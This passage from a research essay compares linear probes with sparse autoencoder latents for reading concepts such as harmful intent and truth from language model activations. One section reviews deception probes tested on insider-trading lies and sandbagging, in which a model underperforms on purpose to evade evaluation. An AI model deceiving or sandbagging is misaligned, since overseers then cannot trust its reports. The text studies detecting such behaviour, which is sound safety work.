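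Peng and colleagues observed this pattern for words that start with A. With 512 latents, the best latent fired on 96% of words beginning with "ab". That fell to 24% with 2,048 latents and was 95% with 131,072. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents per text as the largest one. Too strict a limit on active latents may therefore cause more splitting than too small a dictionary does. That would fit the results on the 113 datasets, where probes improved with the number of active latents but dictionary size mattered little.

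Chanin and colleagues doubted that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE would solve absorption, so the two accounts disagree about the remedy. The recovery principle assumes that training finds a nearly optimal dictionary with the right number of active latents. Except for the TopK type, Barin-Pacela and colleagues' SAEs did not find good dictionaries even with 100 features and plenty of data. Peng and colleagues used TopK SAEs, so their results may be compatible with these. But they can't check their latents against a model's true features, and SAEs of different sizes could agree because of a shared bias. They also haven't yet tested the theory on the residual stream, where most of the probing comparisons took place.

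The theory also leads to a different explanation of manifolds. Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary features can produce curved shapes if their strengths are correlated, and they recovered the curves for dates and colours from small sets of latents. If they are right, a larger SAE with suitable sparsity should represent these concepts more compactly, whereas Bhalla and colleagues' account implies that researchers need methods that look for whole curves.

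The direct evidence on whether missing features cause the gap is mixed. In DeepMind's study, finetuning the SAEs on chat data helped, as expected if they lacked features common in chats. Adding the probe's own prompts did not help further, although it should have made the missing features much less rare.

### Misleading latents and complex concepts

Latents for misleading patterns do not explain why sparse probes do worse than linear probes. Such latents exist, and Fomin's dataset shortcuts are examples, but a linear probe can use the same patterns in the raw activation. If misleading latents were the main problem, removing them should also help a lot, but removing Fomin's shortcuts barely changed the result.

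It is harder to test whether harmful intent is too complex. Smith and colleagues note that SAE probes tend to do better on simple concepts for which one latent is highly relevant. They add that the few cases where SAEs clearly beat other methods often involve simple properties, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern for searching text). This is what you would expect if complexity matters, but SAEs may also learn simple concepts most cleanly.

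For harmful intent, probes that used five or more latents closed most of the gap, so the concept does not seem to need hundreds of features. Smith and colleagues also considered whether "harmful" is a vague label that depends on the values of whoever applies it. If it were, it would be surprising for a linear probe to generalise almost perfectly to prompts from other collections.

SAEs can also do worse than a linear probe when the label depends on a single feature, as they did on Barin-Pacela and colleagues' artificial data. Complexity could still widen the gap for real concepts, since a judgement about harm might depend on more features than a sparse probe can use, even when every latent is correct.

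## Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A linear probe can outscore an SAE latent without having found how the model represents the concept, so a higher score doesn't show that the latent missed that representation. The probe may have learned the task mostly from its labels rather than from the model's representations, or it may read information that later layers don't use.

### Control tasks

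Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

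A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could have reached most of that accuracy by memorising words. This is one reason to prefer linear probes. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on the real tags, but the second was 5.4 points more selective.

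The control score depends on the model as well as the probe. To memorise a tag for "cat", a probe has to recognise "cat" in the activation, which is easier if the model encodes word identity clearly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control task on similar grounds. Its prompt-based probe got 74% of the random tags right. By that measure it would be the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion.

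Control tasks for harmful intent need a different design, because the label belongs to a whole prompt. If each prompt gets its own random label, a probe can't learn anything that carries over to new prompts, so it will score about 0.5 on held-out data. The random labels have to depend on something that recurs in the test set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which states from a model's written reasoning will help when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes' AUROC was on average 0.284 higher than the shuffled control's, so they detect more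 than position.

As a control for a harm probe, the analyst could give each source dataset a random label. A probe would probably learn those labels easily, since Fomin's classifier identified a prompt's dataset from raw activations 86% of the time. High accuracy on this control would mean the harm probe may also be using a prompt's source to predict harm.

### Readable but unused

Even a selective probe may read something that doesn't affect the output. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a probe may detect from the activations that "cabinet" is singular, but the verb depends only on "keys". *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses this kind of noun as its example of a property that varies with the context without affecting the model's next word.

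Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can read a property the model doesn't need for its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help with the task. Yet a probe on one of these models identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a probe on a model trained on all tenses and 50% for guessing. Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. A probe on a similar model that started from random vectors was only 61% accurate.

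These models were small and the probes had a hidden layer, so the exact figures may not apply to linear probes on language models. But a language model should be even more likely to encode properties that a particular answer doesn't need, because almost any property of a text helps to predict some later word.

A probe can also find a direction the model doesn't use, even when the model uses the concept. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained regression probes to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations at the end of each name. To test whether the model uses a probe's direction, they took the activations for two people, such as one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s, and replaced the first activation's component along that direction with the second's. If the model uses the direction, its prediction for the first person should move towards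 the 1980s.

The probe trained without a penalty on large weights fitted the birth years best, with a squared error of 0.07 against 0.25 for a probe with a penalty (the years were rescaled to have a variance of 1). But swapping along the unpenalised probe's direction left the squared error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Swapping along the penalised probe's direction reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 that Emneby and colleagues achieved by searching directly for the direction that gave the best swaps.

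The reason is clearest along the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The probe's weight on component v is

w = cov(v, f) / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov(v, f) is the covariance between the component and the birth year f, σ² is the component's variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the model uses a component with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with birth year. Without a penalty, its weight is 0.5. Another component has nothing to do with birth year and has a standard deviation of just 0.01. In a sample of 8,000 people, its covariance with birth year will still be about 0.0001 by chance. Dividing by its variance of 0.0001 gives a weight of about 1.1. This useless component dominates the probe's direction, although it barely affects the score because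 it varies so little. With λ = 10,000, the value that worked best in the experiment, the two weights become 0.22 and 0.00009.

Testing on fresh data would expose a chance correlation, but a correlation can be real and still play no part in what the model does. The same problem appeared in a small transformer for which the researchers used every possible input, so there was no sampling error.

Safety probes are usually logistic regressions with some penalty, which should make them less vulnerable. But analysts normally choose the penalty for accuracy, whereas Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing it by the effect of interventions. As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariance with the label, which for a yes-or-no concept is proportional to the difference between the class means. This difference is a pattern rather than a filter, which is a reason to expect it to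 work better than an ordinary probe when researchers intervene on a model.

### Deception probes on new kinds of deception

Probes can fail on new data even when the model's activations contain the information they need. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations in role-playing scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider trading datasets, and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation. Probes trained on each of those datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950.

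The role-play data were enough to train a better probe. Yoo and Skapars built a new probe from the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, adding at each step the component that most improved the score on the target dataset. They still learned the probe's weights only from role-play data. With 8 to 15 components, it nearly matched the probes trained on the target data, scoring 0.929 on the harder insider trading set and 0.832 on sandbagging. The ordinary probe had evidently given too much weight to components that were useful only for role-play. This resembles the failure on new combinations of features in artificial data.

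Choosing components this way requires labelled target data, so it shows what is possible but isn't a practical method. Selecting the components that the role-play probe weighted most was no better than using the full activations. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model read the texts at the two extremes of each component and judge whether the contrast would generalise. Using the 19 components it rated highest raised the score from 0.706 to 0.881 on insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The researchers didn't intervene on any components, so it is unknown whether the probed model uses the ones that transfer.

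Part of the difficulty may be that deception is several things. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT using Apollo's design, which pairs honest and deceptive system prompts. They varied the prompts to cover specific types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

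With the standard prompts, the average AUROC was 0.689. The best single alternative raised it to 0.721, and choosing the best type of prompt for each dataset raised it to 0.797, though this last figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each type by its test score. The largest improvement was on a dataset of lies about facts that the model knew, where prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, far more than the layer or the facts in the training data.

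Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. This doesn't show that the model has a separate representation for each kind of lie, since each dataset could have its own superficial cues. It seems likely that different kinds of lie share some of their representation, because five of the principal components that Yoo and Skapars selected were useful on more than one target. But the model may still not represent deception as a single concept that one probe or one latent could match.

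Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, looked for shared directions in another way. They asked Llama 3.2-3B to answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the main directions along which these averages differed. The probe used only each text's positions along the top three directions.

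On five deception and five sycophancy datasets (sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear), these probes usually transferred better than probes on full activations, though they sometimes did worse on new examples from their own training dataset. A small set of directions can therefore be a better basis for a monitor even if it fits the training data less well. Researchers originally hoped for the same benefit from SAE probes, but unlike an SAE, this method searches for directions related to a particular behaviour.

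### Taking a truth probe apart with an SAE

*Decodability is Not Causality* uses an SAE to compare what a probe reads with what affects the model's behaviour. In its main experiment, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct received factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and replied "True" or "False". A published truth probe still separated true statements from false ones at layer 20, with an AUROC of 0.98.

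The researchers ranked the SAE's 16,384 latents in two ways. The first used the size of w · dᵢ, the overlap between the probe's weights and each latent's decoder direction. The second used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each latent's value would change the model's preference for "True" over "False". Twelve latents appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, compared with less than one expected by chance.

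They then removed groups of latents by subtracting fᵢ(x) dᵢ from the activation. Removing 16 latents that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing latents that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random latents changed 1%. The probe-only latents had a larger effect on the probe's score. When they ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%.

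However, the overlap w · dᵢ is a poor measure of what a probe reads because it leaves out how strongly each latent fires, which mattered a lot for the "short" latent. *Decodability is Not Causality* also reports a test that accounts for firing strength by selecting 16 latents by their contribution to the truth probe's score. Removing them changed 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole probe direction (18.1%) and nearly three times as many as removing the 16 latents with the greatest overlap. Only 3 latents were in both groups.

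The results are therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. They show that the geometry of a probe's weights is a bad guide to which latents affect behaviour. But the latents that best accounted for this probe's score also had the largest effect on the answers, so the results don't show that the probe reads something the model doesn't use.

In a test with 800 statements, removing the shared latents changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The latents influence the model's tendency to answer "True", which is different from its decision to deceive, so the earlier effect wasn't a return to honesty.

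The researchers left an ordinary logistic regression probe out of the main analysis because its top latents depended on the regularization penalty. Only about 4 of the top 30 latents stayed the same between no penalty and the strongest one tested, although training accuracy never fell below 98%. An analyst will therefore reach different conclusions about which latents such a probe relies on from equally accurate versions of it.

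### Steering with probes and latents

Another intervention is steering, or adding a direction to the activations while the model writes. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on detection and steering for 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE latents. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero.

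| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For detection, prompting means asking a separate language model whether the concept is present. Choosing the SAE latent with labelled examples almost closed the SAE's gap in detection, so most of that gap came from inaccurate descriptions. But the better detectors were no better at steering. The detection task was fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so these results are weak evidence about concepts that depend on context.

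The linear probe was nearly the best of these methods at detection and the worst at steering. The birth-year experiment would lead you to expect this, although Wu and colleagues steered with the probe's raw weights and didn't test whether converting them to a pattern would help. A single direction can work for both. Their own method, which trains one direction for both tasks together, scored 0.938 on detection and 0.543 on steering.

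Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in a reply, *Steering LLMs?*, that the benchmark underestimated SAEs. They matched latents to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", by measuring how well each latent's firing predicted each tag, and kept the 50 best pairs that passed further checks. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents worked about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of finetuning that had scored about 0.6 in the original benchmark. That score is well above the original scores for difference of means and linear probes, but below the score for prompting.

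Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and tested how well each method could steer towards them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched for concepts that some latent matched well. Jørgensen and Hansen's simpler labels also improved prompting results. A safety researcher usually starts with a particular concept, such as deception, and can't replace it with one that the dictionary happens to contain.

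One of the reply's checks estimated each latent's influence on the model's output, but leaving that check out made little difference. Latents chosen only for when they fired still tended to steer the model towards the matching topic. So for simple topics, a latent that detects a concept well often affects the output in the expected way. The study didn't test whether this holds for deception or harmful intent.

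### The limits of interventions

In the AxBench tests, stronger steering made models worse at following instructions, whatever the steering method. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) tested SAEs, probes and other methods on simple topics such as coffee and chess, and found that interventions often made the text less coherent and that prompting did better. So if steering against "harmful intent" reduces harmful answers, the model may just be writing worse answers of every kind. Researchers can check for this by measuring unrelated abilities and by making equally large changes in random directions.

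Removing a direction has a different weakness, since the information may survive elsewhere in the activation. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a new probe after each removal. In one small transformer that tracked nested brackets, removing the first probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, yet a new probe could still read the bracket depth perfectly. The drop therefore showed only that the model was sensitive to a change in that direction, not that it needed the information removed. Unchanged accuracy would have been just as ambiguous, because the model could have read the same information from somewhere else.

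Jiang then removed one probe direction after another until linear probes did no better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% when random directions were removed. For one model, removing a single direction had reduced accuracy by only 0.02%. The experiments used simple tasks and models much smaller than those in most SAE studies. Even repeated removal may leave nonlinear information intact, and it may also remove other information that the model needs. Still, the results show why we can't judge how much Gemma relies on information about truth from the 18.1% of answers that changed when the truth direction was removed.

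*Representation Without Control* (2026) describes reading a direction and steering with it together as a stronger test than either alone. But a direction can pass both parts even if the model doesn't normally use it. Jiang cites a 2024 finding by Makelov and colleagues that an intervention can change the output through a pathway that is otherwise dormant.

Changing an activation along a probe's direction can change the model's output even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. Suppose the first dimension of an activation is 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, but later layers ignore it. The second dimension is always 0 in normal use, but changing it would affect the output. A probe along (1, 1) detects the concept perfectly. If we take the activation of a text without the concept, (0, 0), and replace its component along (1, 1) with that of a text with the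 concept, (1, 0), we get (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because the second dimension is no longer 0, which wrongly suggests that the model uses the probe's direction to represent the concept. Testing each dimension separately would reveal the error, but in a real model nobody knows in advance which directions to separate.

Searching directly for directions that change the output is especially likely to find such pathways, because the search selects for any such change, regardless of the pathway that produces it. Steering can also have this problem, because it often pushes activations beyond their normal range.

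Even a clean intervention supports only a limited claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of refusal. A probe that predicts refusals shows that refusal is decodable at the layer it reads. If changing the activations there changes how often the model refuses, the intervention works under the conditions tested, but researchers can't yet say that they have found the mechanism of refusal or that the intervention will work on a new jailbreak.

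## What a gap shows about the model's own representation

When a linear probe beats every SAE latent, it predicts the analyst's labels better, but it may not identify how the model represents the concept. That depends on what it takes for a model to represent something, which philosophers of cognitive science have tried to define. On their accounts, the method that predicts the labels more accurately can be worse evidence of how the model represents the concept.

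### When a model represents a concept

Machine learning researchers often call any internal activation a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the word in a stricter sense, in which a model's representations help to explain what it does. Harding proposes three criteria for saying that the activations at some layer represent a property:

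- The activations carry information about the property.
- The model uses that information to perform its task.
- The activations can be wrong about the property for a particular input.

The amount of information is the mutual information

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where Z is the label, h is the activation and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A probe's expected loss can't fall below H(Z | h), so a successful probe sets a minimum on the information. Suppose that half of the prompts are harmful, so that H(Z) is 1 bit. A linear probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the label. If an SAE probe has a loss of 0.5 bits, the latents carry at least 0.5 bits. They may carry more that this classifier failed to extract.

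To represent a property, a model must use the information it carries about that property. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age although the tree has no use for it. To test for use, Harding would reduce the information about one property and see whether the model does worse. The change has to make every plausible probe for that property less certain and leave probes for other properties almost unaffected, though real interventions only approximate this.

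Harding illustrates the third criterion with BERT, an early language model, and the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Suppose BERT classifies the sentence as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can change the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun and everything else stays the same. If BERT becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes the same pattern of explanation for brains and simple machines, in which correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure.

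Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this last criterion because accuracy alone doesn't explain success. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right works perfectly for a driver who stays on them, and an accurate map doesn't help a driver who always holds it upside down. Yetman instead requires the state to play a causal role in behaviour that stays reliable when circumstances change a little. Yetman still agrees that carrying information is not enough to make a state a representation, and allows that a system can have an inaccurate representation.

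These criteria apply to the activations that probes and latents read, because probes and latents are not themselves parts of the model. Any accurate classifier shows that the activations contain the information. Harding distinguishes two further uses of a probe, locating the layers where information is easy to extract and approximating how later layers read it. A high score is evidence that a probe does the first well, but little evidence that it does the second, because logistic regression doesn't take later layers into account. Standard SAE training doesn't either, so for both probes and latents, the second use needs evidence from interventions.

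### From a better score to the model's concept

People who take the winning probe to have found the model's concept rely on an argument like this:

1. The probe predicts the labels better than the SAE's latents do.
2. It can do so only if the activations carry information about the concept.
3. If the activations carry information about a concept, the model represents it.
4. The direction that best predicts the labels is the one the model uses.
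5. So the probe has found the model's representation of the concept.

The first premise is often true, though not for every model and dataset. The second is true only in a weak sense, because the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the concept. Yetman discusses an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on activations from the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model to separate true statements from false ones. The probes worked on six datasets, but their accuracy collapsed on negated versions of the same statements, sometimes to below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not more generally.

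Yetman replies that such a probe still shows that the activations carry information about truth, if only indirectly. Cells in the primary visual cortex respond to patterns of light on the retina, yet the brain uses their signals as information about objects. This is a good defence of probing as a way to find information, but it doesn't save the argument, which requires that the probe found the representation of truth itself.

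The third premise is false, because models trained only on past-tense sentences carried information about tense that they did not need for their task. The fourth is also false, because the best-fitting birth-year probe read a direction that had almost no effect on the model's predictions.

The model may also misrepresent the concept being probed. In DeepMind's test, a prompt kept its harmful label even if a jailbreak got past the model. If a jailbreak works by making the model judge a dangerous request harmless, a probe that still gets the label right must be detecting something other than that judgement, such as traces of the original wording. If the jailbreak leaves the judgement intact but stops it from affecting the answer, the probe could be detecting the judgement itself. The probe's accuracy is the same in both cases. Changing the judgement to "harmful" should make the model refuse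 more often in the first case, but in the second the judgement is already correct.

The SAE's failure is not evidence that the model uses what the probe found, because a poor dictionary would do worse than the probe either way.

### From a missing latent to a missing concept

The opposite argument is shorter:

1. No latent matches the labels.
2. If the model represented the concept, the SAE would have a latent for it.
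3. So the model does not represent the concept.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the second is doubtful. The SAE may have split or absorbed the concept, spread it over many latents, or never learned it because it was too rare in the training text.

Yetman's warning about failed probes also applies to latents. A simple probe's success is good evidence that information is present, but its failure is poor evidence that the information is absent, because a more powerful method might still find it. A single latent's failure is even weaker evidence of absence, because nobody trained the latent to find the concept.

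A missing latent is still some evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept, and this evidence is stronger when the SAE finds more of the model's concepts. Suppose an SAE has a matching latent for 60% of the concepts a model represents and, by luck, for 5% of those it doesn't. For an analyst who starts at 50%, finding no latent lowers the probability that the model represents the concept to about 30%. If the SAE finds just 20% of the model's concepts, the probability falls only to 46%. Nobody knows what share of a model's concepts an SAE really finds because there is no list of the model's true features to check against, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* points out.

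The first premise can also be false. A latent may look like a poor match because the labels are wrong, as they sometimes were for the latent that responds to ungrammatical sentences, or because the model's concept isn't quite the same as the analyst's.

### When the model has a near relative of the concept

In a comment on Smith and colleagues' post, a reader imagined that the SAE had found a latent for "schmarmful intent", a concept that has a 0.98 correlation with harmful intent as the benchmarks define it. The latent could accurately reflect how the model sorts requests and still score lower than a probe trained on the benchmarks' labels. The reader suggested that researchers who want to understand the model should care more about schmarmful intent than about the benchmarks' definition.

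Whether the probe or the latent ranks higher can depend on what they have to predict. Suppose an analyst labels 500 of 1,000 prompts harmful and the rest harmless. The model treats 450 of the harmful prompts as harmful and the other 50, all framed as fiction, as harmless. It treats every harmless prompt as harmless, and it refuses exactly the prompts it treats as harmful. The probe reproduces the analyst's labels perfectly, and the latent fires exactly when the model treats a prompt as harmful. The probe then has the higher AUROC for predicting the labels (1 versus 0.95), while the latent has the higher AUROC for predicting refusals (1 versus 0.95).

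The reader proposed a test along these lines, in which the methods predict whether the model will refuse. This is a better test of what the model represents, but it isn't conclusive. Refusals depend on more than harm, and a latent could predict them because it detects refusal rather than harm. A linear probe trained directly on refusals would probably predict them best. The informative comparison is between a probe trained on the harm labels and a latent chosen with the same labels, on prompts where the labels and the refusals differ.

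If the model represents a concept closely related to the labelled one, the mismatch can explain only a small gap, unless the two concepts differ more on the test data. When positive and negative examples are equally common and errors are spread evenly between them, a correlation of 0.98 means that the concepts agree on 99% of prompts, so a latent that tracked the model's concept perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.99. An AUROC of 0.80 would require a correlation of only 0.6, which is hard to call closely related. But the correlation could be high on ordinary requests and much lower on new jailbreaks, and the gap would then widen out of distribution. DeepMind observed such a widening for sparse probes, though imperfect SAEs could also cause it.

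It can also be hard to tell which of two closely related properties a state represents. Shea suggests asking which correlation matters most for the task that learning or evolution has shaped the system to perform. Strengthening that correlation should improve performance the most, and weakening it should do the most damage. For example, a developer might train a chat model to refuse whatever human raters marked as harmful. Where the raters and a benchmark disagree, matching the raters more closely would improve the model's performance on its training task, and matching the benchmark more closely would not. By Shea's test, the model's state would be more likely to represent something close to the raters' standard, in which case a probe trained on the benchmark would be reading a related but different property.

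Shea describes this test as fallible and applies it only to natural properties, because an artificial property such as "harmful, and with no noise anywhere in the system" would otherwise always win. The test can also end in a tie, as it does in one of Shea's cases, ALCOVE, a small neural network that sorts objects into categories. Strengthening a middle unit's correlation with an individual object would improve the sorting exactly as much as strengthening its correlation with the object's category. Shea has to choose between them by asking which reading better explains how the network works. Harding accepts that if researchers can't change the information about one property without changing the information about another, it may be indeterminate which of the two the model represents.

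Whether the difference between the model's concept and a human definition matters depends on the purpose. Understanding the model's concept helps to predict its behaviour, but not necessarily to make that behaviour meet the human standard. A company that wants to block harmful requests needs to apply its own definition of harm, so a probe trained on its labels suits that job. Researchers who want to know why a jailbreak works need to understand how the model represents harm.

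### Four possibilities behind the same gap

A method tracks the model's concept if its score follows the state the model uses. A probe can outscore a latent when both methods track the model's concept, when only one does, or when neither does. The table lists the predictions for each case, with harmful intent as the concept. In the table, an intervention adds either the pattern recovered from the probe or the latent's decoder direction to the activation.

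| What tracks the model's concept | Behaviour | Interventions | Errors against the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Both scores predict refusals, even where the labels don't | Both change how often the model refuses | Both methods err on prompts that the model misjudges, and the latent makes some further errors |
| Only the probe | The probe predicts refusals better | Only the probe's pattern has the expected effect | The latent's errors are unrelated to the model's |
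| Only the latent | The latent predicts refusals better where they differ from the labels | Only the latent's direction has the expected effect | The latent errs where the model does, and the probe is often right there |
| Neither | Both predict refusals only as well as the labels do | Neither does better than a random direction | Neither method's errors match the model's |

The gap alone is consistent with every row of the table. Even when the latent and the probe track the same state, a high firing threshold can give the latent a much lower AUROC than the probe.

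The possibilities are hard to tell apart because their predictions differ mainly on prompts where the model's behaviour doesn't match the label. If 1% of prompts are like this, a test set of 1,000 contains only about ten useful cases. Researchers would do better to collect such cases deliberately, for example jailbreaks that succeed and harmless requests that the model refuses. DeepMind's test set contained both kinds, but the researchers scored the methods against the labels, not the model's responses. Mishra and colleagues did compare linear probes with behaviour, and their results suggest that a linear probe applied just before the reply may well be tracking something the model uses.

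One concept can also fall under different rows for different inputs. The main latent for "starts with S" agreed with the corresponding probe on many words. On "short", however, another latent had absorbed the "starts with S" feature, and only the probe tracked the model's representation. Averaging the gap across a dataset can hide these differences between inputs.

Tracking is a matter of degree as well. Harding considers this an advantage of the criteria and suggests that the threshold for calling something a representation should depend on what researchers want to explain.

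### What the gap says about SAEs

Smith and colleagues left open why their SAEs did worse than linear probes, and they doubted that models contain one set of "true concepts". They still counted the result as evidence that SAEs are the wrong tool for this kind of task.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputed part of this in an exchange with Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study. Nanda would have been satisfied if the SAE probes had come close to the linear probe. Nanda took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept for the model or because the SAEs were poor. Nanda was also pessimistic because SAEs had failed at other tasks and had known defects such as absorption, and because their few successes seemed contrived.

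Marks replied that sparse probes are the wrong test, because even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable latents might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. In Marks's view, the experiment tested a claim about classifiers rather than SAEs, namely that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts.

A hypothetical case supports Marks. Suppose a model has no general concept of harm but has 200 features for particular dangers, such as explosives or poisons. Each harmful prompt involves one danger, and all 200 are equally common. A perfect SAE has one latent for each. A probe limited to 20 latents detects only 10% of the harmful prompts and has an AUROC of 0.55, while a linear probe can combine all 200 directions and may do very well. A comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's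 post about the 113 datasets, makes a similar argument and adds that a model may not represent some of the tested properties linearly at any layer, in which case a dense probe succeeds by combining many loosely related features. One reply conceded that the results are consistent with SAEs that capture the model's own concepts rather than the ones analysts want. But such SAEs would still be much less useful in practice.

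Marks's objection doesn't cover all of DeepMind's evidence. Linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. That result counts against the SAEs themselves, because neither a closely related concept nor a limit on the number of latents can explain it. Marks accepts that poor reconstruction is a reason to think less of SAEs. But the lost information may be something only the probe used, so the drop doesn't prove the SAEs missed the model's concept.

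Marks would prefer experiments in which people use their understanding of latents to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues used this approach to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender, without labelled data that isolated gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task, which Marks takes as a sign that the task was easier than it had seemed.

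The model's own concepts could matter in a harder case that Marks describes, where a model might answer with either what it thinks is correct or what it thinks the human believes is correct. If the two always match in the labelled data, a probe can't learn the difference from the labels. An SAE might still have separate latents for the two processes, because its training doesn't depend on those labels. If it has learned this distinction, the SAE could be more useful than a probe with a better score.

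Another participant in the discussion compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which also group data without labels. Such methods are useful for a first look at the data, but they leave things out and draw odd boundaries, and a supervised method usually does better once the analyst has a hypothesis. On this view, there is no reason to expect latents to be the model's true directions, so a gap is unsurprising and is little evidence about the model. Marks mostly agreed, and added that researchers who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model's concepts should lower their expectations.

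### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the negative and positive results on SAEs concern different tasks. In probing and steering, the analyst starts with a known concept, and simpler methods usually win. SAEs are most useful when the analyst wants to discover unknown concepts, such as which properties of news headlines attract readers. An SAE provides a long list of candidates, and the analyst picks those that predict the outcome.

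One explanation for the losses on known concepts is that a reconstruction discards information. This isn't sufficient by itself, because a nonlinear encoder can also make information easier to read. The explanation for the successes is stronger. A latent that misses half of the cases is a poor detector, but it can still suggest the right hypothesis. The analyst can then label texts for the proposed concept and test it without using the latent again.

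Researchers at Anthropic studied a language model that wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Using a method closely related to SAEs, they found that units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active at the end of the first line. Interventions confirmed that the model was planning the rhyme. A linear probe for "rabbit" might have detected the same information, but only if someone had thought to look for it there.

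The model's version of harmful intent may be an unknown concept, even though the analyst's version is a known one. Nobody can label examples of the model's version before finding out what it is. An analyst could look for latents that predict refusals where the harm labels fail to, describe what those latents have in common, label new prompts to match the description, and train a linear probe on them. The analyst would then need to intervene on the model to test whether it uses what the new probe detects.

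Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their division is not strict, because SAEs have had some success with known concepts. They also acknowledge that some researchers consider acting on known concepts the more important problem. Their argument is about how useful SAEs are, not how the model represents concepts. A latent can lead to a good hypothesis about news headlines even if it doesn't match anything the model uses in its computation.

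## Whether agreement between probe and latent supports a claim

When a latent fires on the same prompts that a probe for harmful intent flags, the match is evidence that both have found something the model represents, but only if the latent would probably have failed to match had the probe succeeded for the wrong reason. A match can look like strong evidence even without meeting this condition, because nobody trained the latent to find harmful intent. A mismatch is weak evidence about the model.

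### Agreement as evidence

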